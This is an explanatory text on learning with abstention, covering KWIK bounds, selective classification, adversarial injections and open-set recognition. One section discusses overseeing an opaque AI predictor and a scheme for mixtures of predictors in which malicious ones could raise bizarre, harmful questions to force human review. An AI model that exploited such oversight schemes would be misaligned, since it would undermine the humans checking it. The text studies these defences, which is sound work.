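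Counting the votes of 3.5 billion rules is also slow. Sayedi and colleagues give a much faster method for "or" rules without negation, and they note that results for these rules carry over to "and" rules. The learner keeps a list of features whose role is still undecided. If an input has a feature known to be in the rule, the answer is "yes", and if it has only features known to be irrelevant, the answer is "no". Otherwise, the learner guesses "yes" if the input has two or more undecided features and abstains if it has one. A wrong guess settles at least two features and an abstention settles one, so with n features, twice the number of mistakes plus the number of abstentions cannot exceed n. A learner with 20 features might make 10 mistakes and never abstain, or make 4 mistakes and abstain 12 times.

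Li and colleagues asked in 2008 whether some "dimension" of a hypothesis class could predict how many abstentions it requires. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found one for noise-free yes-or-no questions. Their measure, ELdim(H, k), is the largest number of rounds on which an adversary can force a learner to abstain or err, if the learner may err at most k times. They also give an algorithm that never exceeds this number, which is the best worst case any deterministic learner can achieve. With k = 0, the measure gives the best possible KWIK bound.

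In a small example, each rule labels every number up to some cut-off "yes", and the cut-off is 1, 2, 3 or 4. If the learner may not err, the adversary can ask about 2, then 3, then 4, and answer "yes" to the first two. Each answer rules out only one cut-off, so the learner abstains three times. If one mistake is allowed, the learner can answer "yes" to the question about 2, and if that is wrong, the cut-off must be 1. The adversary does better by asking about 3 first, which splits the four rules evenly, but it can still force only two rounds in total. So ELdim is 3 for k = 0 and 2 for k = 1.

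### When the true rule is missing

All of these numbers depend on realizability, meaning that the true rule is in the class. Otherwise, demanding no wrong answers stops making sense, as Balsubramani notes. To measure how quickly the demand fails, Zhang and Chaudhuri let the true labels disagree with the best rule in the class on up to l inputs. They found a finite class for which an adversary can force at least l mistakes from any learner that abstains only finitely often. For some infinite classes the number is l + d, where d is the number of mistakes the adversary could force if there were no disagreements.

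Suppose, for example, that the class contains only the rule "orange papayas are good", and the rule holds for every papaya but one. The learner can't tell from earlier tastings which papaya is the exception, so it either abstains on every papaya it hasn't tasted or eventually answers and risks being wrong. Adding every version of the rule with one exception would give the class a million extra rules, and the learner would again be looking for a singleton.

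For numerical problems, a natural remedy is to accept a rule that is only approximately right. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relaxed the KWIK definition this way in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*. Their "agnostic" version lets the best rule in the class differ from the truth by a limited amount and loosens the accuracy required of answers correspondingly. They proved that a learner efficient in this sense still makes an efficient reinforcement learning agent, but found that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems.

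The toll road example shows how errors add up. The agent worked out the toll for [0, 1, 1] by subtracting one known toll from another, 3 − 1 = 2. If each toll may differ from the linear formula by up to 0.1, the result of the subtraction may be off by up to 0.2. The toll being predicted may itself differ from the formula by another 0.1, so the agent knows only that it lies between 1.7 and 2.3.

The same looseness can make the number of abstentions grow exponentially with the number of weights, because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Suppose the learner sees vectors of length 1 whose dot products with one another all lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and every observed value is 0. If the true weights are all zero, the next value will also be 0. But if the weight vector equals the next input, the next value will be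 1, and the formula gives values between −0.2 and 0.2 for all the earlier inputs. If the truth may differ from the formula by 0.2, the earlier zeros are no evidence against this weight vector. The learner can't tell whether the next value is 0 or 1, so it has to abstain unless it is allowed an error of half a unit, and the same thing happens with the next vector.

With 2,000 weights, a standard probability argument shows that there can be more than 480 million such vectors, and the learner may have to abstain on all of them. If the learner knew the formula was exact, 2,000 abstentions would be enough.

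*Online Learning with Abstention* analyzes regret instead of absolute accuracy. Regret is the difference between the learner's total loss and that of the best available rule chosen with hindsight. It remains meaningful when every rule is wrong, but low regret relative to a bad set of rules is a weak safety guarantee.

### A predictor that nobody can look inside

A system that imitates human judgement is likely to face both difficulties, because the class of possible human answers is enormous and no simple rule captures it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posed an open problem about such a system. A powerful predictor answers 100,000 questions a day on a person's behalf, and the person has time to check only one by answering it themselves. A day is bad if it includes even one bad answer. Christiano asked how many bad days there will be before the predictor is reliable, assuming the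 questions come from the same distribution every day.

The problem assumes that some good-enough predictor exists and that the actual predictor never falls more than 10 bits behind it in total log loss. Log loss rises by one bit each time the probability given to the correct answer halves. A mixture of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally weighted models, one of them good enough, has this property because it gives the whole sequence of correct answers at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the good model gives it.

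Suppose the person checks one random question a day. In the worst case, each bad day contains only one bad answer, which the check finds once in 100,000 days on average. Each discovery may use up only one of the ten bits, so the errors could continue for a million days, or about 2,700 years.

If the predictor were an explicit mixture, the person could do much better by answering the question on which the models disagree most. That would limit the bad days to about 1,000, or less than three years. Christiano doubted that any method could guarantee fewer, since a thousand equally plausible models might each make one odd prediction of their own.

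An opaque predictor, such as a large neural network, doesn't come with a list of models to compare. It could generate questions that it is likely to answer badly, but some questions are hard for any predictor, so a poor score doesn't show that a better answer was available. The useful questions are those that the good-enough predictor would have answered much better, and there is no obvious way to measure that difference without having that predictor.

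Christiano was especially interested in a harder version with a separate question for every string of up to 100 bits, over 10³⁰ in total. The system answers a large question, such as how many 100-bit prime numbers there are, by repeatedly splitting it into smaller ones. One absurd count deep in this tree of questions can spoil the final answer, and nobody could check more than a tiny part of the tree.

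*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* deals with a simplified version of the problem that has n predictors. One is good, the others may be malicious, and nobody knows which is which. Searching for the question the predictors disagree on most is risky, because a malicious predictor could disagree on a bizarre question so that a person has to read it, and the question itself could do harm.

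The scheme therefore takes questions only as they come up. If the predictors with good records roughly agree, the system gives their shared answer. If they differ significantly, it passes the question to the human, gives the human's answer, and rescores every predictor. A malicious predictor can still force the system to consult the human, but only on a question that somebody was already asking.

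In the simplest case, where answers are noise-free and each disagreement exposes at least one bad predictor, this is the enumeration algorithm again, and a thousand predictors would need at most 999 human answers. The proposal's goal for the general case is a roughly linear number of questions, but it includes no proof that this can be reached. Predictors could also disagree when the system can't stop to ask. A partial remedy is to search ahead for questions on which the predictors will differ, but the search has to be weak, because a powerful one could find the questions that a malicious predictor was designed to raise.

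The scheme assumes that at least one predictor in the mixture is good, which is often called a grain of truth. This assumption is weaker than strict realizability because the good predictor can make small errors. If no predictor is good, agreement among them is little evidence that they are right. Adding predictors makes it more likely that one is good, but each addition may also require asking the human another question.

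### When an adversary controls only some of the inputs

KWIK bounds are so large partly because an adversary may choose every input. Most real streams mix ordinary cases with occasional strange or hostile ones. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) models this situation. Clean inputs come from one fixed distribution, and an adversary can inject any number of others. The labels are always correct, even for injected inputs, but the learner never finds out which inputs were injected. Its error count includes every wrong answer and every abstention on a clean input, but not abstentions on injected inputs.

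The number of errors in this model depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. A class is said to shatter such a set of inputs. For example, suppose a papaya is good if its softness, measured on a continuous scale, is above some unknown cut-off. The rules can label any single papaya either way, but no cut-off makes the harder of two papayas good and the softer one bad, so d = 1.

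A fully adversarial environment can make even this class impossible to learn. It shows a papaya in the middle of the range that is still uncertain, and half of that range stays uncertain whichever label it reveals. It can repeat this forever, so a KWIK learner never stops abstaining.

The same cautious learner does very well when the stream includes clean inputs. It abstains only on papayas that are softer than every known bad one and harder than every known good one. A new clean papaya can fall into this gap only if it is closer to the cut-off than every earlier clean papaya on its side. At most two of the first t clean papayas are the closest on their side, so the chance that the t-th falls into the gap is at most 2/t. Over a million clean papayas, the learner abstains on fewer than 29 on average and never gives a wrong answer. Injected papayas can't increase the number of these abstentions,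 because their labels are correct and can only narrow the gap.

This approach fails for singletons, although they also have d = 1. The rules disagree about every input the learner hasn't seen, so it would abstain on nearly every new clean input. It does better to predict "no" and risk one mistake. To separate the two situations, Goel and colleagues measure uncertainty by the probability that the surviving rules shatter k random clean inputs. Their learner considers how each possible answer would change this probability. If it would stay high either way, the learner abstains. If one answer would make it drop sharply, the learner predicts the other, so that a mistake would greatly reduce its uncertainty.

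Their algorithm needs to know the distribution of clean inputs. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* restates its guarantee as at most d² log T expected mistakes and 6d expected abstentions on clean inputs, over T rounds. The factor d² arises because the algorithm works through the values of k one at a time. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, removed the extra factor by combining them in a single score,

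Θ = ρ₀ + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + βᵈρ_d

where ρ_k is the probability of shattering k random clean inputs and β > 0 sets the balance between mistakes and abstentions. The score starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1. Each mistake reduces it by at least a quarter, so there can be at most d log(1 + β)/log(4/3) mistakes. The expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most 2T/β. With d = 10, a million rounds and β equal to a million, that allows about 480 mistakes and two clean abstentions, however many inputs the adversary injects.

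Someone who deploys a system rarely knows the exact distribution of ordinary inputs, and the guarantees are much weaker without it. In that setting, Goel and colleagues could handle only classes with d = 1 and a few special cases, and the total error grows roughly as √T. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that no algorithm can do better than √T for some classes with d = 1. They also found an algorithm for straight-line boundaries in the plane, and its error is roughly T^(2/3).

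*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension. It applies to an oblivious adversary, one that fixes all its injections before the run starts. Blanchard and colleagues then showed that, against such an adversary, a learner can keep its mistakes to about T^α and its expected clean abstentions to about dT^(1−α) for any α in [0, 1). For some classes, no learner can improve on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor.

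Ignoring constants, a million rounds with d = 1 could mean 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 clean abstentions. Cutting the mistakes to about 32 raises the abstentions to about 32,000. In the hardest classes, a learner that makes at most a fixed number of mistakes, however long it runs, may have to abstain on a constant share of ordinary inputs. Some classes are much easier. With the cut-off rule, for example, the cautious learner made no mistakes and didn't need to know the distribution.

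An adaptive adversary, which can react to the learner's earlier answers, is harder to handle. For linear classifiers with p features, Blanchard and colleagues add a term of p⁵ log⁵ T to the mistake bound. With only ten features and a million rounds, that term is about 50 billion before constants, so the bound is uninformative until runs are far longer.

The injection model also changes what the learner needs from a mentor. Against an oblivious adversary, Blanchard and colleagues get essentially the same guarantee when the learner sees the right answer after each prediction but never after abstaining. A KWIK learner needs the answer only when it abstains. However, a KWIK bound limits the total number of abstentions, whereas the injection model limits only those on clean inputs. If an adversary injects 100,000 strange cases, the learner may abstain on all of them, so a doctor who reviews every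 abstention could have 100,000 extra cases to read.

All these guarantees still require one rule in the class to label every input correctly, including the injected ones. Otherwise an adversary could inject inputs that every surviving rule gets wrong, like the good green soft papayas, and the learner would never abstain on them.

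## How can a classifier refuse the cases it is likely to get wrong?

A hospital might want a program to read the X-rays it can classify reliably and pass the others to a radiologist. The hospital may accept a small number of errors, and it does not usually face an adversary who chooses every image. Selective classification is the study of systems like this, which answer some cases and abstain on the rest.

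El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, treat such a system as two functions. One is an ordinary classifier f, which has an answer for every input, and the other is a selection function g, which decides whether to give that answer. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate on those cases:

selective risk = (share of all cases answered wrongly) / coverage

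Suppose a hospital's X-rays fall into three groups, and the classifier can tell them apart.

| Group | Share of X-rays | Error rate if answered |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 1% |
| Blurred | 20% | 8% |
| Unusual | 20% | 40% |

If the classifier answers everything, its selective risk is 10.2%. If it abstains on the unusual images, coverage falls to 80% and selective risk to 2.75%. If it answers only the clear ones, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 1%. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the classifier abstains more or less often.

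### Chow's rule

The standard rule for choosing a point on this curve comes from C. K. Chow, who studied abstention in character recognition in 1957 and published a general analysis in 1970. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and c for an abstention. If the most likely answer is right with probability p, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − p. The classifier should therefore answer when 1 − p < c, or p > 1 − c.

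If the penalty for abstaining is 0.1, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. At exactly 90%, answering and abstaining have the same expected penalty. In the X-ray example, it would classify the clear and blurred images and abstain on the unusual ones, for an average penalty of 0.042 per image. The average would be 0.102 if it classified every image and 0.046 if it classified only the clear ones. If there are only two possible answers and the penalty for abstaining is more than 0.5, the classifier should never abstain, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

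The rule also works when some errors are worse than others. The classifier finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss is greater than c. Suppose the loss is 1 for a missed pneumonia, 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.1 for an abstention. The classifier should then answer "healthy" if the probability of pneumonia is below 10%, answer "pneumonia" if it is above 50%, and abstain in between.

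Losses can be hard to assign, since a missed pneumonia and ten minutes of a radiologist's time aren't measured in the same units. The hospital could instead set a maximum selective risk and ask for the highest possible coverage, or set a minimum coverage and ask for the lowest risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The classifier finds the answer with the lowest expected loss, gives it if that loss is below some threshold, and abstains if the loss is above it. If the loss is exactly at the threshold, the classifier may have to choose at random between answering and abstaining.

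But a maximum selective risk can lead a classifier to answer cases that Chow's rule would refuse. Suppose the hospital asks for a selective risk of at most 5%. The clear and blurred images together have a risk of only 2.75%, so the classifier can make more errors and still meet the target. The optimal classifier therefore also answers about a quarter of the unusual images, picked at random, even though it gets 40% of them wrong. This raises coverage to 85% and selective risk to exactly 5%, but it is a poor result for the patients with unusual X-rays.

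Chow's rule needs the true probability of each answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that this is difficult to estimate, especially with deep neural networks. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the classifier only has to determine which side of the threshold a case is on. If the threshold is 90%, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 93% or 99%.

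Errors in confidence estimates matter when they move a case across the threshold. If the threshold is 90% and a network reports 92% confidence in "pneumonia" when the true figure is 80%, it will answer a case that it should refuse. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule, which uses one threshold for all classes, doesn't give the best tradeoff between errors and refusals when the estimates contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class. A hospital could then require 97% confidence for "pneumonia" and keep the threshold for "healthy" at 90%.

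### Answering only when every rule agrees

A classifier can use the version space to decide when to abstain, without estimating probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied perfect learning, which requires zero selective risk with certainty. Like KWIK enumeration, their learner answers only when every surviving rule agrees, but it trains on m labelled i.i.d. examples and learns nothing from its abstentions. They proved that if the true rule is in the hypothesis class H, no other learner that is certain to make no mistakes has higher coverage.

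For a finite class, the coverage is at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m

with probability at least 1 − δ, where N is either the number of rules or the number of possible inputs, whichever is smaller.

To derive the bound, suppose the surviving rules disagree on more than a share ε of all cases. None of the m training examples can be a case where they disagree, because its label would have eliminated at least one of them. For any particular set of survivors, the chance that all m examples miss those cases is at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^N possible sets, so the chance that this happens for any of them is at most 2^N(1 − ε)^m. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

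In the two-feature papaya problem, N is 4 because there are four kinds of papaya. After 137 tastings, we can be 99% confident that the learner will classify at least 94.6% of new papayas without error. An ordinary learner would classify every papaya but might get almost 5% of them wrong.

This favourable comparison doesn't hold for larger problems, because the number of examples needed grows with N for the perfect learner but only with the logarithm of |H| for the ordinary one. For "and" rules over 20 features, an ordinary learner needs 532 tastings to be 99% sure of an error rate under 5%. The perfect learner's bound is about 14.5 million tastings for 95% coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener used singletons to show that some classes need a number of examples proportional to |H|.

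For an infinite class, coverage can be zero however much data the learner has. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the boundaries are straight lines in the plane. The positive cases lie on one arc and the negative cases on another, and the arcs bulge towards each other. The learner can be sure that a point is positive only if it lies inside the polygon whose corners are the positive training examples. But a new positive case lies on the arc, just outside the polygon, so some line that fits the training data would put it on the negative side. Negative cases have the same problem in reverse, so the learner abstains on every new case, although an ordinary learner would do well.

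This arrangement of the data is unusually bad. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that when the data form a finite number of bell-shaped clusters, coverage for linear boundaries approaches 100% as the training set grows. The learner is also easy to run. To decide on a new point, it adds the point to the training data, first as a positive example and then as a negative one, and checks each time whether a straight boundary still fits. It abstains if one fits both times.

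All of this depends on realizability. El-Yaniv and Wiener later dropped that assumption in *Agnostic Selective Classification* and aimed only to match the best rule in the class on the cases the learner answers. Under certain conditions on the data, the share of cases on which the learner abstains still shrinks towards zero. But the learner can now make mistakes, and if the best rule is poor, matching it does not make the learner accurate.

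### Two models instead of infinitely many

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, found a case where checking two rules is enough to determine whether all the surviving rules agree, even when there are infinitely many. Their system translates English questions into database queries. It assumes that each word contributes a fixed set of query terms, but it isn't given the information about which word produces which terms.

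Suppose the system has seen the queries for "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". It can work out the query for "area of Ohio" by taking "cities in Ohio", subtracting "cities in Iowa" and adding "area of Iowa". The words "in" and "of" contribute nothing. The same kind of reasoning gave the unpaid toll of 2 on the bottom route. The system can answer any question it can build by adding and subtracting earlier ones, and it abstains on the rest.

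A classifier can check whether all the translation rules that fit the data give the same output for a question by comparing just two of them. It chooses one fitting rule, then picks a second at random from the fitting rules around it. If all the fitting rules agree on the output, these two will too. If some differ, the rules that match the first one form a slice with no thickness, like a sheet of paper inside a box, and a randomly chosen rule has zero probability of landing on that slice. So if the two rules agree, all of them do, with probability 1.

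Khani and colleagues tested the system on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. It produced the right query for 59% of the test questions and abstained on the others. The best system at the time got 91.1% right, but it could not guarantee which answers were correct.

The zero errors are encouraging because real English doesn't fit the system's assumptions exactly, so the proof didn't cover this test. But the system answered only about 165 of the 280 questions (59%). Even if the questions were a random sample, no errors in 165 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.8%.

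The method can also select which examples to label. If the system can already work out the query for a question, a label for it adds nothing. Khani and colleagues labelled only the questions whose queries the system couldn't work out, and reached the same share of correct answers with half as many labelled examples.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A neural network for recognising photographs gives each possible label a score, usually scaled so that the scores are positive and add up to 1. It has no usable version space, but we can make it abstain, most simply by requiring the top score to exceed a threshold. The scores are often poor estimates of probability, but *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) showed how to choose a threshold that still carries a guarantee.

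Their method needs a trained network, a target error rate and a set of m labelled examples that the network has not trained on.

1. Sort the examples by the network's top score.
2. Try a threshold, and count how many examples the network would answer and how many of those answers are wrong.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk from these two counts.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise, try a higher one.
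5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about log₂ m times.

The bound b in step 3 is the error rate at which the network would have only a small chance, δ′, of making as few mistakes as it did. If it made no mistakes in n answers, b is the solution of (1 − b)ⁿ = δ′. The method tries several thresholds, and one might look good by luck, so it divides the total allowed failure probability δ by the number of thresholds to get δ′. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.001, it tries 13 thresholds. A threshold with 1,000 answers and no mistakes would then have a bound of 0.94%.

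The guarantee doesn't require the scores to be accurate probabilities. If the scores rank the cases badly, the bound still holds, but the network has to abstain more often or may miss the target.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. With 99.9% confidence, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 2% while answering 59% of the test images. When only the first guess counted, they could answer 26% of the images with the same limit on errors. The procedure treats the network as a black box, so it can also be used with the much better image classifiers developed since 2017.

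The method does need i.i.d. data, because errors on the labelled examples provide information about future cases only if both come from the same distribution. If the Army had tested the legendary tank classifier this way on more photographs from the same sunny and cloudy days, it would have obtained an excellent bound, but that bound would not have covered photographs taken under other conditions.

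### Returning several answers

Conformal prediction deals with uncertainty by returning a set of labels instead of abstaining. The set contains the true label with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose there are 999 labelled examples. The method gives each one a score for how badly its true label fits the network's output, then takes the 900th smallest score as a cut-off. For a new input, the set contains every label that scores no higher than the cut-off. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the examples, its true label's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions among the other scores, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

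A clear X-ray might get the set {healthy} and a doubtful one {healthy, pneumonia}. The 90% guarantee applies to all the sets together, so it may not hold for the one-label sets alone if those are treated as answers and larger sets as abstentions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sets contain the true label, and 400 sets have only one label. All 100 misses could be among those 400, which would make the selective risk 25%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method directly limits the error rate on the answered cases. Both guarantees fail under distribution shift.

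### Arbitrary test inputs

An adversary who finds one confident mistake can defeat any preset confidence threshold by submitting the same input thousands of times. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) showed that a classifier can withstand this attack if it sees a batch of unlabeled test inputs before deciding which ones to answer.

Suppose a papaya is good if its softness lies between two unknown limits, and every papaya in the training data was bad. The good range must then fit inside one of the gaps between the training papayas, but it could be any gap. A learner that predicts only when every rule consistent with the training data agrees would have to abstain on every papaya of a new softness. A learner that sees a batch of test papayas can limit its abstentions to gaps that contain more than, say, ten of them, and label the rest bad. It makes at most ten mistakes,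 because the good range lies in only one gap.

Their general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Choose a rule h that fits the labelled training examples.
2. Search the hypothesis class for another rule that also fits them but disagrees with h on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If the two rules disagree on more than a share ε of the test batch, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
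4. Otherwise, stop and use h to answer whatever is left.

Suppose h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, counting only the inputs it still answers. Then the true rule would meet the conditions in step 2, so the algorithm couldn't have stopped. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Every rule Rejectron uses fits the training data, so it never rejects a training example, which makes it unlikely to reject many new inputs from the training distribution.

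The guarantee uses the VC dimension d. With n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, let

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier misclassifies at most a fraction 2ε\* of new test inputs and rejects at most a fraction ε\* of inputs from the training distribution. For d = 1 and δ = 0.01, these limits are 19% and 9.5% with ten thousand examples of each kind, and about 2.2% and 1.1% with a million of each. An ordinary learner needs far fewer examples for the same accuracy, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the classifier's slower rate is unavoidable for some classes.

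The guarantee has other limitations. The classifier has to wait for a batch, which suits a daily scan for banned images better than a self-driving car. The share of test inputs it rejects is at most its rejection rate on the training distribution plus the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the test inputs look nothing like the training data, the classifier may reject all of them. The guarantee also requires that the correct answer for any given input stay the same and that the true rule be in the class. If the best available rule is wrong on up to 2% of cases in both distributions, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and its rejection rate on ordinary inputs are both below 5%.

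Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and tested them on a set in which half the images were near-copies of a few letters that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier that doesn't use unlabelled test data, got 77% of its answers wrong. This is hard to reconcile with its reported rejection rate of 24%, because even if it answered and misread every near-copy, they would make up only about 66% of its answers. The simplified method trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and rejected images that were clearly from the test set. With a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate and rejected few ordinary letters.

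When the other half of the test set was upper-case letters instead, SelectiveNet rejected almost nothing but those letters, and its error rate was 0.81%. An ordinary confidence method can therefore cope with some natural shifts, although its training doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Selective classifiers under distribution shift

Recent work suggests that such success is unreliable. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) distinguishes semantic shift, in which new classes typically appear, from covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the possible labels stay the same. X-rays from a different hospital are an example of covariate shift, which the paper describes as underexplored in selective classification.

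*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested selective classifiers under covariate shift on sheared, rotated and moved versions of a simple artificial dataset; on CIFAR-10C, a set of small photographs with five levels of corruption; and on Camelyon17-WILDS, a cancer detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system. It compared each classifier with an oracle, an imaginary system that gives all of the classifier's correct answers before any wrong ones. If the classifier is 90% accurate, the oracle can answer 90% of cases without an error.

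As the shift became more severe, the classifiers fell further below the oracle. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* concludes that abstention no longer picks out the easy cases and that the classifiers become "over-confidently wrong". But the growing gap does not by itself show that the confidence scores rank cases less well than before, because even a random ranking falls further behind the oracle as accuracy drops. At 50% coverage, a random ranking is 5 points below the oracle for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 30 points below for one with 70% accuracy. Either way, the result for the hospital is much the same, because a threshold chosen on the original data now lets through more errors than intended.

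*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* recommends combining selective classification with a better ranking method or a separate check for distribution shift. In a formal version of that check, called testable distribution shift, a learner may reject the entire test distribution instead of choosing which inputs to answer, as *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains. A hospital that used such a test might have to send every X-ray from a new scanner to a radiologist, including the ones its program could have read correctly. Several groups have found efficient algorithms for testable distribution shift and for the model that Goldwasser and colleagues introduced, and these algorithms require assumptions only about the training distribution.

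## Can a classifier recognise kinds of things it has never seen?

A blurred photograph of a cat is hard for a classifier trained on cats and dogs, but one of its two labels is still right, whereas both are wrong for a picture of a tractor. Chow's rule refuses to classify an input when even the most likely label is doubtful, so it works for the blurred cat. But if the network gives "dog" a probability of 99% for the tractor, the rule accepts that label.

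Open-set recognition means sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting any that belong to none of them. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formally defined it in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). Out-of-distribution detection is broader and covers any input unlike the training data, including an ordinary chest X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner. Most of the research concerns new classes. Researchers call a new class "near" if it resembles the known ones, as a wolf resembles a dog, and "far" if it doesn't, as with a tractor.

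### Open space risk

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of an input's features and accepts the input if the sum is above some cut-off. Suppose one has learned to separate dogs from birds and frogs. If we start from any input it labels a dog and move in a direction that doesn't lower the sum, the label stays the same however far we go. The classifier accepts everything on one side of a boundary, so it labels a raccoon on that side a dog, even if the raccoon is far from every dog in the training data. More training examples of dogs, birds and frogs may tilt or shift the boundary, but they can't make it enclose the dogs.

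Scheirer and colleagues measure this problem with the open space risk of a classifier f:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier accepts x and 0 elsewhere. O is open space, the region far from known examples, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the positive training examples. The ratio is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space.

Suppose there are two features, the dogs fill a disc of radius 1, and S is a disc of radius 10. A straight boundary through the middle of S, with the dogs just to one side, accepts half of S, an area of 50π. Dogs fill π of that area, so the open space risk is 98%. A circular boundary of radius 1.1 around the dogs has a risk of about 17%.

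The classifier should minimize R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E measures its errors on the training data and λ sets how much they matter. Without R_E, it could achieve a very low risk by accepting almost nothing. Scheirer and colleagues' method adds a second flat boundary on the far side of the dogs, so the classifier accepts only the slab between the two boundaries. In the example, a slab just wide enough for the dogs still has a risk of about 92%, because it runs all the way across S.

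The formula also doesn't specify how to measure "far". Two photographs of the same dog can differ more, pixel by pixel, than a photograph of a dog and one of a raccoon.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, measured distance with a neural network's own scores. An image classifier produces one raw score per class, v₁ to v_N, and usually turns them into probabilities with a function called softmax:

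P(class j) = e^(v_j) / (e^(v₁) + … + e^(v_N))

Softmax probabilities for the known classes always add up to 1, even when the picture shows none of those classes. Bendale and Boult's replacement, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class.

1. For each training image that the network classifies correctly, record all N scores. A hammerhead shark usually gets high scores for other sharks and large fish too, and low ones for baseballs.
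2. Average these lists of scores within each class.
3. Measure how far each image's scores are from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances (the top 20 in the main experiment). The fitted curve gives F(d), the probability that an image at distance d is an outlier for that class.

A new image then goes through three more.

4. Take the ten classes with the highest scores. Multiply the score of the class in place i by 1 − F(d)(10 − i)/10, so that an image far from the average of its top class loses up to 90% of that score.
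5. Add up everything removed, and make the total the score for "unknown".
6. Apply softmax to all N + 1 scores. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

(The formula printed in the paper has e^(−(d/λ)^κ) where F(d) should be, which would penalize the images closest to the average.)

In a simplified case with three classes, a photograph of a rock gets scores of 8 for "baseball", 3 for "jeep" and 2 for "dog". Softmax converts these scores into a 99% probability of "baseball". But baseballs usually produce a different pattern of scores, so suppose the method moves 75% of the top score to "unknown". "Baseball" then has a score of 2 and "unknown" has 6, and softmax gives "unknown" a probability of 92%.

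Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 15,000 photographs from 360 categories that the network had not learned, and 15,000 "fooling" images, artificial pictures that people can't recognise but that networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Half of the images it should have rejected were fooling images, though, so the total says less about natural novelty. Whoever made the fooling images had raised one class's score without adjusting the scores of related classes, which is exactly what OpenMax checks. (Inputs optimized to pass the detector itself are a harder test.)

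Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, but only as measured in the space of scores. An unfamiliar species of shark produces nearly the same scores as a familiar one, so OpenMax is unlikely to reject it.

### High confidence far from the data

A threshold on softmax also fails for a mathematical reason. Most image networks have used ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

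Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input x, the network's confidence at αx approaches 100% as α grows. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each, so the line from the origin through x eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there on, each class's score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing score and the rest increases without limit. Softmax converts a large gap into near certainty. With two classes and a gap of 0.5 times the distance from the origin, the confidence is 73% at distance 2, 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20.

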